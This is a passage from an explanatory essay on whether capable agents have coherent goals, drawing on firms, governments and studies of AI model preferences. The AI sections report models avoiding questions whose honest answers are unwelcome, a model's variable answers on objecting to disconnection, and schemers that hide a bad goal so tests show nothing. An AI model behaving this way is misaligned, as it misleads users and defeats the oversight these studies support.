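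The reply is strongest for the airline. Even for its smallest flights, choosing the fares and the number of seats at each fare together would mean searching more than 10<sup>1000</sup> combinations. No computer can check them all, so the airline has to simplify the problem. That doesn't justify this particular simplification, and 25 years is a long time to keep one while computers improve. But the 14% is the gap between the airline and an ideal, and it may be impossible for any real company to close all of it.

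A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple electricity bidding operation would cost about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The second study estimates that the best possible bids would have earned firms between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the auctions. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that every hour of the year is as profitable as the early evening. Most firms were also already earning some of that money. A bidding operation might therefore not have paid for itself at the smallest firms, but it almost certainly would have at a firm like Guadalupe, which achieved 6% of a large possible gain.

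Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate of what it would cost to set supermarket prices store by store. Without one, defenders of the chains can always say the cost must exceed $16 million, since otherwise the chains would have changed their prices. That makes the theory impossible to test, just as any preferences can be made to look consistent if outcomes can be redescribed without limit. This defense is harder to make for the insurance company, because its executives didn't know about the problem and so can't have decided it was too expensive to fix.

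The difficulty of coordination also helps explain why capability has mixed effects. A capable firm can be very consistent in one narrow area and badly coordinated overall. Reliant's bids came from a trading desk that dealt with one market and had a lot of money at stake. A larger firm can afford such a desk, which makes its choices in that market more consistent with maximizing profit. But as a firm grows, it also adds routes, stores and divisions whose decisions affect each other in ways no single desk can handle, so it divides the work and relies on simple rules to coordinate them.

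### Profit as an assumption

None of these failures clearly comes from conflicting goals, so they are weak evidence on whether capable firms have more unified goals than others. The studies also weren't designed to answer that question. Most assume that the firm wants profit and measure how far it falls short. A firm that steadily gave up some profit to protect jobs would get the same score as one that wanted only profit and was bad at earning it.

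A better test would measure how much profit each division of a firm gives up to avoid a layoff, win a point of market share or prevent an accident. Similar trade-offs across divisions would suggest that the firm has settled its conflicts, even if it has many goals. If the trade-offs differed widely or changed in response to the latest complaint from a manager, Cyert and March's description would fit better. Researchers could repeat this in firms of different sizes to find out whether more capable firms settle more of their conflicts or have the resources to operate with more of them unresolved.

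## Do capable governments pursue consistent goals?

Governments have become the standard example of agents that can do a great deal without having one objective. This is because public agencies have no measure like profit, which a firm's owners can at least use to choose between options when its departments disagree. For decades, the US government supported tobacco prices for farmers while it paid for campaigns against smoking.

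### Why agencies have so many goals

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson attributes the difference to what managers control. Agency managers usually can't keep the money they save, have little freedom in hiring and buying, and must serve goals that other people chose. Legislators write those goals into law, often as a compromise between members who wanted different things. Courts, the president and interest groups then add their own demands.

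Suppose a state agency wants to build a bridge cheaply and quickly. The law may also require it to buy domestic steel, give some of the work to small companies, hold public hearings and protect a marsh. Each rule serves a goal, but nobody has told the agency how much delay to accept to protect a hectare of marsh. Wilson concludes that such constraints shape managers' behavior more than the agency's main task does.

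The results of government work are often hard to measure. A police chief can't see what most officers are doing, and the crime rate depends on much besides policing. A tax office, by contrast, can count the returns its staff process and the money they collect.

Political pressure can make goals vaguer. Pandey and Wright (2006) surveyed managers in state human service agencies and found that some kinds of political influence were associated with less clear goals. Managers whose agencies had unclear goals were also less sure what their own jobs required.

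An agency can cope by working from a list of things to avoid. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives such a list for the US Air Force, which includes obsolete equipment, other services taking over its missions, and a smaller share of the military budget. When President Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money, it still protested because its share had shrunk.

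### Missiles in the palm groves

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. Allison uses the crisis to compare three ways of explaining what governments do. He imagines someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The observer will assume that a single player is trying to win. Most people explain foreign policy the same way, as if a government were one person pursuing a goal, and Allison calls this the rational policy model.

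An observer who has watched a few games of chess may suspect that several organizations each move their own pieces according to a routine. Allison calls this the organizational process model and based it partly on Cyert and March's theory of the firm. Or several players with different aims may be bargaining over every move, which Allison calls the bureaucratic politics model. Black might then lose a knight and gain nothing as a side, while the player who controls the black rook becomes more important.

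The Soviet launch sites show why the choice of model matters. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes elaborate efforts from the start to conceal the operation. Yet the sites were so badly camouflaged that an American U-2 spy plane photographed one on October 14. Anyone who models the Soviet Union as a single actor has to find a reason for this, such as a secret wish to be discovered.

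Yesin (2013), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives a more mundane explanation for the failure to hide the missiles. He served in Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces. The units brought their standard camouflage nets, which were made for coniferous forests, and hung them in palm groves where the trees stood 10 to 20 meters apart. Crews also had to line up the launch equipment to raise the missiles, and CIA analysts recognized this layout from photographs of Soviet bases.

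Yesin blames secrecy and haste as well as routine. To keep the plan secret, Soviet leaders told only a few staff officers, none of whom knew how to hide missiles. They also set a deadline so tight that soldiers worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain. The leaders had a clear and stable goal of hiding the missiles until they were ready, but the secrecy of their planning made the missiles easier to find.

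The Americans also had coordination problems. On October 4 a committee approved a U-2 flight over western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later. According to Allison, the State Department spent part of that time pressing for safer alternatives such as drones, while the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly. They settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes. Everyone wanted to know what was in Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force also wanted control of future U-2 missions.

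*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examines the internal logic of Allison's three models and concludes that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the 1999 revision of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unsolved. One difficulty is that following a routine can itself be a sensible choice. An army that designed new nets for every deployment would waste money and time, so one bad result doesn't prove that standard nets were a bad policy.

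### What does a year of life cost?

A better test of consistent choices is whether a government pays similar prices for the same thing. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States, and divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saves. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

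Tengs later wrote a report for the NCPA, a think tank whose full name was the National Center for Policy Analysis. It includes these examples:

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved | Share of target group reached |
|---|---|---|
| Advising pregnant smokers to quit | less than zero | 80% |
| Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease | $236 | 80% |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | about 55% |
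| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3% |
| Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | 100% |

At these prices, $45,000 saves about three days of life at the phosphorus plants, but it would save 192 years of life if it were spent on screening the newborns whom the program misses.

In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated how many years of life the whole country lost because of such differences. They took the 185 measures with national data and asked experts how widely each was used. Together, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham then calculated the effect of spending the same amount on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life saved first. This would have saved 1.23 million years of life, which they equated to 60,200 more lives saved every year.

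The figure of 60,000 became famous, and Graham described the loss as "statistical murder". Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, shows that the figure is much weaker than it looks. Of the 185 measures, 90 would have been the responsibility of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs and Graham nevertheless treated at least 59 of the others as partly or fully in use. Their calculation therefore moved money to better programs that, in many cases, nobody was spending. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily, but Heinzerling doubts that they would have, because the controls were so expensive.

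Some measures also appeared more than once, with different estimates. In the first study, controlling arsenic at glass plants cost $2.3 million per year of life saved according to one analyst and $51 million according to another. The emission controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times in the second study. Some of the apparent inconsistency in spending therefore comes from disagreement among analysts.

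The method also favors some programs over others. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life saved, so preventing a nonfatal illness or protecting a river counted for nothing. They discounted future years by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. Rules against carcinogens score poorly because cancer mostly kills older people, long after they were exposed.

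Even if we accept the calculation, it is weak evidence about whether any one agency is consistent. More than half of the possible gain was in medicine, and reallocating money within the EPA would have produced less than 2% of it. Much of the rest depended on private decisions, such as whether a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking.

The large differences in cost are better established than the estimate of 60,000 lives. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, had already found striking gaps between agencies when they compared 57 programs. They also found that changing the dollar value of a life within a broad range usually didn't change which policies were worthwhile. But Graham worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

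In a more recent example, British public bodies have put different values on a year of healthy life. NICE, which decides which drugs the National Health Service should pay for, for many years generally accepted those that cost up to £20,000 or £30,000 per healthy year. In 2015 the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service's existing treatments produced a healthy year for about £13,000. If they are right, spending £30,000 on a drug that gives its patients one healthy year takes about 2.3 healthy years from other patients, because there is less money for their care. The Treasury has told ministries to value a healthy year at £70,000 when they assess new projects. That figure reflects what people say they would pay for better health, so it needn't equal the health service's costs. Still, by the 2015 estimate, the £70,000 a ministry might spend to gain one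 healthy year could produce about five in the health service.

The law sometimes prevents agencies from being consistent. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, although presidents have ordered agencies to weigh costs and benefits wherever the law allows. Two agencies could agree on the value of a life and still make contradictory decisions because the law lets only one of them use that value.

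### Do vague goals make agencies worse?

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, measured how much room agencies' goals leave for interpretation. One of their four measures, priority ambiguity, is close to a lack of goal unity. It is higher when an agency lists many goals and targets, which makes it harder to tell which come first. Another measure is higher when an agency judges itself by opinions or by the amount of work done instead of by results. Employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals generally rated their agencies lower on matters such as productivity and work quality, though this did not hold for every combination of measures.

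Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, extended this research to individual programs. Programs with vaguer goals tended to get lower scores from the White House budget office. But half of a program's score depended on results, including whether it had met its targets. A program without measurable targets could hardly prove that it had met them, so part of the correlation comes from how the budget office defined performance.

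Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, avoided some of this overlap by using the budget office's data to measure goal ambiguity and a 2005 survey of federal employees to measure motivation. In agencies with vaguer goals, employees were less likely to say that a sense of public duty motivated them to do a good job. This result is more independent, but the study measured motivation with only one survey question, and motivated employees can still do a job badly.

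On this evidence, clearer goals go with better performance, the opposite of what the hot mess theory would suggest. But Wilson's point about measurement offers another explanation, that the kind of work an agency does may determine both how clear its goals are and how visible its results are. An office that mails pension checks has a clear goal and visible results, while an embassy has neither. Giving the embassy a target for the number of meetings it holds would make its goals less ambiguous, but could have the same effect as the garage's bonus for repairs.

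### One goal and a deadline

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. The deadline was public, and anyone with a television would be able to see whether NASA had succeeded.

The goal of landing on the moon within the decade helped NASA's centers settle technical arguments, even though their interests still differed. Engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, wanted to assemble the spacecraft in orbit around the Earth, while those in Houston wanted to send a small lander down from a ship orbiting the moon. In June 1962 Wernher von Braun, who ran the Huntsville center, accepted the Houston plan because it offered the best chance of meeting the deadline.

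Even so, Kennedy had to defend the moon landing against NASA's other ambitions. In a White House meeting recorded in November 1962, he argued with James Webb, the head of NASA. Webb called the landing one of the agency's top priorities and wanted American leadership in space more broadly. Kennedy told him the landing was the top priority and that he wasn't that interested in space otherwise.

Apollo also had a lot of money. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966, and the work went to companies and laboratories all over the country, which gave many members of Congress a reason to support it. Cyert and March would expect this much slack to let conflicts go unresolved. At NASA, pressure from the president and a clear test of success seem to have kept those conflicts from breaking up the program.

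The unity behind Apollo was limited to that program, and it didn't last. The government was also fighting in Vietnam and starting large antipoverty programs. According to the historian Roger Launius, polls in the 1960s usually found that most Americans didn't think Apollo was worth its cost. NASA's budget was already falling when astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969, and the following year the agency canceled the last three planned missions.

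Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, had similar advantages in 2020. Its goal was easy to check, and almost everyone wanted a vaccine. The government paid for large-scale manufacturing before it knew which vaccines worked, accepting that it might lose money on failed ones to avoid delaying a good one by months. Regulators authorized two vaccines in December, seven months after the program began, but the program fell far short of its target of 300 million doses by January.

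### Is inconsistency always a failure?

Heinzerling's criticism of the life-saving studies is also a defense of governments that seem inconsistent. If citizens want clean rivers, fewer nonfatal illnesses and equal protection for the old and the young, as well as more years of life, then the money spent on the phosphorus plants may have bought several things, and dividing it all by years of life overstates the price of each year.

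This is a good reason not to rank programs by years of life alone, but it doesn't justify every difference. As the hospital's managers showed, an agent can have many values and still trade them off at steady rates. According to Tengs's NCPA report, the government adopted a rule on benzene from waste that cost $19 million per year of life saved, but rejected a safety standard for electrical workers that would have cost $59,000. People may reasonably fear cancer more than accidents, and benzene does other harm, but the benzene rule cost over 300 times as much per year of life. Even if that ratio were too high by as much as the two arsenic estimates differ, the rule would still have cost about 15 times as much.

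Citizens also disagree about what they want and how long they are willing to wait for it. As Arrow's theorem and the example of Eva and Frank showed, these disagreements may lead a government to contradict itself even if every voter and official reasons perfectly.

Some conflict between the parts of a government is deliberate. In a 1926 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the founders had separated powers to prevent arbitrary rule, not to make government efficient. The EPA spent years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it, partly because the judges disagreed with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. Such a reversal counts as poor coordination within the government, but the courts' power to overturn rules also protects people when an agency is determined to carry out a mistaken policy.

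This defense covers courts, vetoes and elections, but not the use of pine-forest camouflage nets in a palm grove or a ten-day delay while two agencies argued about who should fly a plane. Those failures protected nobody's freedom and got in the way of goals that the people involved shared.

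## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

Researchers can test an AI model more thoroughly than a person or an organization. They can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon, or repeat one question 30 times without the model remembering its earlier answers. The results still conflict, mostly because some tests measure how well a model's choices fit together and others measure how much its mistakes vary.

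### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of language models are coherent. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving a horse, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

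A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so the researchers fitted a utility function in which each outcome's number varies around an average. Suppose the kayak's number averages 1.0 and the horse's 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference between them then averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1. The kayak's number is higher about 73% of the time, so the function predicts the model will choose the kayak in about 73% of attempts. The researchers used a computer to adjust the averages and variances to match the model's recorded choices as closely as possible, then checked each function against choices they hadn't used to fit it.

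The functions predicted these choices better for more capable models, and cycles became rarer. Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

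These results are about whether the models' choices are consistent and, as with the hospital's managers, aren't evidence that their goals are unified. The models' trade-offs also aren't necessarily good. The function for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

By contrast, one test suggests that more capable models are less consistent over time. The models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the more closely its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve gives the distant future considerable weight. But an agent that keeps this curve as time passes will reverse its own plans, much as Dan planned to wait for $120 and then took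 $100. The researchers did not observe any reversals, though, because they only compared immediate payments with later ones.

### Always picking "A"

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled option A. But it chose the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car, regardless of order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models that are indifferent between two options pick the same letter every time if they can't answer that the options are equal. They therefore count such cases as ties, which improves the fitted functions' predictions.

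Even if this pattern reflects indifference, it can lose a model money. Suppose a model is choosing between its car and a sum of money, and it picks whichever is mentioned first for any sum from $2,000 to $6,000. A trader asks whether it would rather have $2,000 or the car, and it gives up the car for $2,000. He then asks whether it would rather have the car or $6,000, and it pays $6,000 to get the car back. The model now has the same car and $4,000 less. These order effects were rarer in larger models, which supports the claim that consistency grows with capability.

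Researchers can also offer models answers that express no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the possible answers to moral dilemmas.

### Is more of a good thing always better?

If a model would rather see a drug cure most cases of a disease than receive a kayak, it should also prefer a drug that cures every case to the kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to check the conclusions of *Utility Engineering*. They took 100 of its outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ranked from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one, so any drop counts as a failure.

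On average, models passed in about 60% of cases. They understood the ladders, since they picked the better of two versions 97% of the time when comparing them directly. The contradictions appeared only when the models compared the versions with something else.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
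| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model works through the question in writing before it answers. Reasoning this way helped most models, including all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both times. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't seem to emerge from capability.

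The test can't settle that because it is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. If each step up a ladder has the same independent chance of a drop, a 60% pass rate means a drop at only about 8% of steps. But a model that preferred the kayak to all seven versions would pass, because its rate of choosing the ladder would stay at zero. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but unusually flat results. With reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which passed much less often.

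The ladders are better evidence that a utility function can fit a model's choices well despite many contradictions among them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven recent models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The other 6% leaves room for a drop on many ladders. Accuracy also varied little with model size. It was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore have leveled off among recent models, though seven models are too few to be sure.

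### Shopping with a budget

Economists have also given language models the tests they use on people. Andrews describes an experiment by Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023), who asked GPT-3.5 to make budget decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT and DeepSeek scored higher than people, while Llama and Qwen may fall within the human range.

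GPT-3.5 scored almost 1 on this test despite being far less capable than today's models, so the test can hardly show whether consistency keeps growing with capability. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and few budgets, and suggests making it harder, since a model can answer many more questions than a person.

High scores also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025), in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate GARP much more often. He recommends testing a model's consistency within one role at a time. That is a sensible way to measure choice consistency, but it doesn't test whether goals are stable, because an agent could pass in every role and still want something different in each.

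Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar split. The models' preferences between investments were almost perfectly transitive, but adding an irrelevant option or changing the position of the options changed their choices. An irrelevant option did not change which nest the ant colonies chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

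### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model says it prefers a kayak, it doesn't receive one, so its choice has no consequence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by making them do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions like those people ask on Quora, and had to choose one question from each pair and answer it.

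More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. But some of the weaker models strongly favored the option in the first or second position, which creates cycles by itself. Without the six most affected models, the correlation was −0.60, and the correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures was −0.43, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, the models chose between work tasks from different industries. Without the models that strongly favored one position, the correlation was only −0.25, which could also be due to chance.

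Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. However, a model that stops favoring the option in one position becomes more consistent without changing what it prefers, so this part of the trend isn't evidence that capable models develop clearer goals.

The experiments also produced some of the best evidence against goal unity. When models could choose between a short and a long version of the same task, they avoided the long version more when the task was sorting words than when it was writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and nearly all preferred abstract questions to the practical ones people usually ask. An agent that only wanted to be helpful would have no reason to do any of this. More capable models made more consistent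 choices, but those choices didn't all serve the purpose their makers had trained them for.

It's also unclear how much these preferences affect anything beyond the choice. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman used models' preferred outcomes as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

### Steady and erratic mistakes

Hägele and colleagues studied the errors models make rather than the preferences they express. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias.

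The calculation is simplest for computer code. Programmers check code with unit tests, which are automatic checks that it either passes or fails. Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times, and we score each version 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If 27 versions pass, the average score is 0.9. Perfect code would always score 1, so the bias is 0.1 and the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from 0.9, which is (27 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 30 = 0.09.

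| Versions that pass | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

For a single unit test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it ranges from zero for a model that never passes to nearly one for a model that almost always does.

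The same thing can happen over a whole set of tasks. Suppose model A has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while model B has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04. Model A's error-incoherence is 25% and model B's is 80%, even though B's answers vary less and its total error is an eighth of A's. B's error-incoherence is higher only because its bias is so small.

The measure is more useful for choosing how to reduce a model's error. Averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten, which would lower model A's error only from 0.40 to 0.31, but model B's from 0.05 to 0.014. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When they averaged the answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size.

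### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The models also fixed errors in real software and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

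The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but had much higher error-incoherence.

Thinking longer doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps attempts that have already gone wrong tend to run long.

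The results for model size were mixed. The Qwen3 models have up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on every group, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance as size increased.

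The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly taking short steps downhill. Each model learned to predict the next step from the current position, then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias again shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

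That conclusion needs some care. Each model always takes the same step from the same position, so "variance" in this experiment is the scatter among runs from different starting points. A small model that stops halfway down the valley may also be bad at descending, in which case its bias reflects a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models are now much more capable. Many questions that were hard for the old models should be easy for the new ones. If the pattern holds, the new models' errors on those questions should be less erratic, and erratic errors should now occur mainly on harder problems.

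### A dispute over a word

Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong in February 2026, objected that readers could easily confuse the measure, which is the share of error due to variance, with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would be almost 100% "incoherent", although it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

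The critique also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the researchers replied that two of their three comparisons showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, but those two were the 2023 survey of opinions and the small models descending a valley. The critique's summary is closer to the results for ordinary language models, which matter most here.

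A third objection was that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide a bad goal until they can act on it. The reply was that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently aim for the wrong outcome. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but while it is hiding the goal, it will give the answers its makers want, and the test will show neither bias nor variance.

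One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The team renamed the measure. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of size as inconsistent and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

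A model with high error-incoherence may still have consistent preferences and stable goals, and may fail only occasionally and unpredictably. The measure excludes a model's successes, which are most of what a capable model does.

### Working for a day without losing the thread

An agent that undoes its own work can't finish a long task, so the length of the tasks that models can complete is indirect evidence of internal coordination, and of stable goals during the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this length with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

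In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check.

Suppose a model has the same chance of ruining a task in each hour's worth of work. With a time horizon of one hour, that chance is 50%. With a horizon of 27 hours, it is about 2.5%. A model could lower the chance by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and repairing them, and either would make its actions work together better. But even with the 27-hour horizon, it would be far from reliable on long tasks, since it would complete 90% of tasks only if they took a person about four hours or less.

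This growth doesn't conflict with the finding that errors become more erratic on longer tasks, because variance can become a larger share of the error while the model becomes steadier overall, as with models A and B. The time horizon more directly measures whether capable models can keep their actions directed at one result.

METR's tests don't show what goals a model would pursue without instructions, because METR supplies the goal and the task ends when the work is done. A model may be well organized in completing assigned tasks and still have no particular goal of its own.

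### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

Developers also try to give models values, such as honesty, that should guide them in every task. If the training works, a model's goals will be stable across situations. Early evidence was encouraging. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when the questions were translated into six other languages or placed in the middle of long software logs. But these were small changes to the same questions, and a model's values may not carry over to a different situation.

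In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested larger changes on older Anthropic models. They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehavior fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of values for its models. Training a model on cases very similar to the test improved its test score, but the model did no better in separate audits.

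The comparison suggests that values carry over better when training covers the reasons for good behavior than when it covers only the behavior. It also shows why a good score on one test is weak evidence of stable goals. Without the audits, the model that had practiced on similar cases, like a student who memorized last year's exam answers, would have appeared just as improved.

Even so, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because one method can work well on one test while most attempts to shape a model's character fall short.

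Neither result shows whether the problem gets better or worse as models become more capable. To find out, researchers could give the same training to models of several sizes and check how far the values carry over to situations the training didn't cover. A larger model might understand the reasons better and apply them more widely. It might also get better at telling situations apart and learn to behave well only in the ones that resemble its training.

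## What can people and organizations tell us about the goals of capable AI?

Nobody can yet measure the goals of AI systems far more capable than today's, so both sides of the dispute also argue from people and organizations. Written out in steps, the case for expecting messy AI goes as follows:

1. People and large organizations are the most capable agents we have long experience with.
2. Their goals are incoherent.
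3. They have stayed incoherent even though it costs them something.
4. The causes of their incoherence will also affect much more capable AI systems.
5. So much more capable AI systems will have incoherent goals.

The opposite case starts from differences between people:

1. People with higher cognitive ability make more consistent choices.
2. Their ability is what makes their choices more consistent.
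3. The trend continues far above the human range.
4. Capability in AI systems works like cognitive ability in people.
5. So more capable AI systems will make more consistent choices.

The evidence for both starting points is mixed. People contradict themselves and pursue conflicting goals. But the firms whose mistakes economists have documented best suffered mainly from crude rules, random error and poor internal coordination. It is much less clear that they suffered from conflicting goals. The persistence of their problems is also only weak evidence that incoherence is hard to fix, because a wasteful firm can survive for decades if its rivals are wasteful too.

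The correlation between ability and consistency of choices is only about 0.2, and experiments haven't isolated ability as the cause. Even if ability does make choices more consistent, that is no reason to expect a single goal, because an agent can trade off many goals at steady rates.

Both arguments also assume that the same causes will operate in machines as in people. A general theory of rational choice could support this assumption, because it would apply to any capable agent, including a machine.

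### What do money-pump arguments prove?

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that mathematical theorems settle whether capable AI will have coherent goals. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a large family of these "coherence theorems". They are usually said to prove that unless an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, it will sometimes end up with less than it could have had, by its own standards. On this argument, capable agents should avoid such losses and therefore act like utility maximizers.

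The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems and argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them proves this.

| Result | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions | Any link to losses |
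| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any limit on what the agent wants |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximizes expected utility | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

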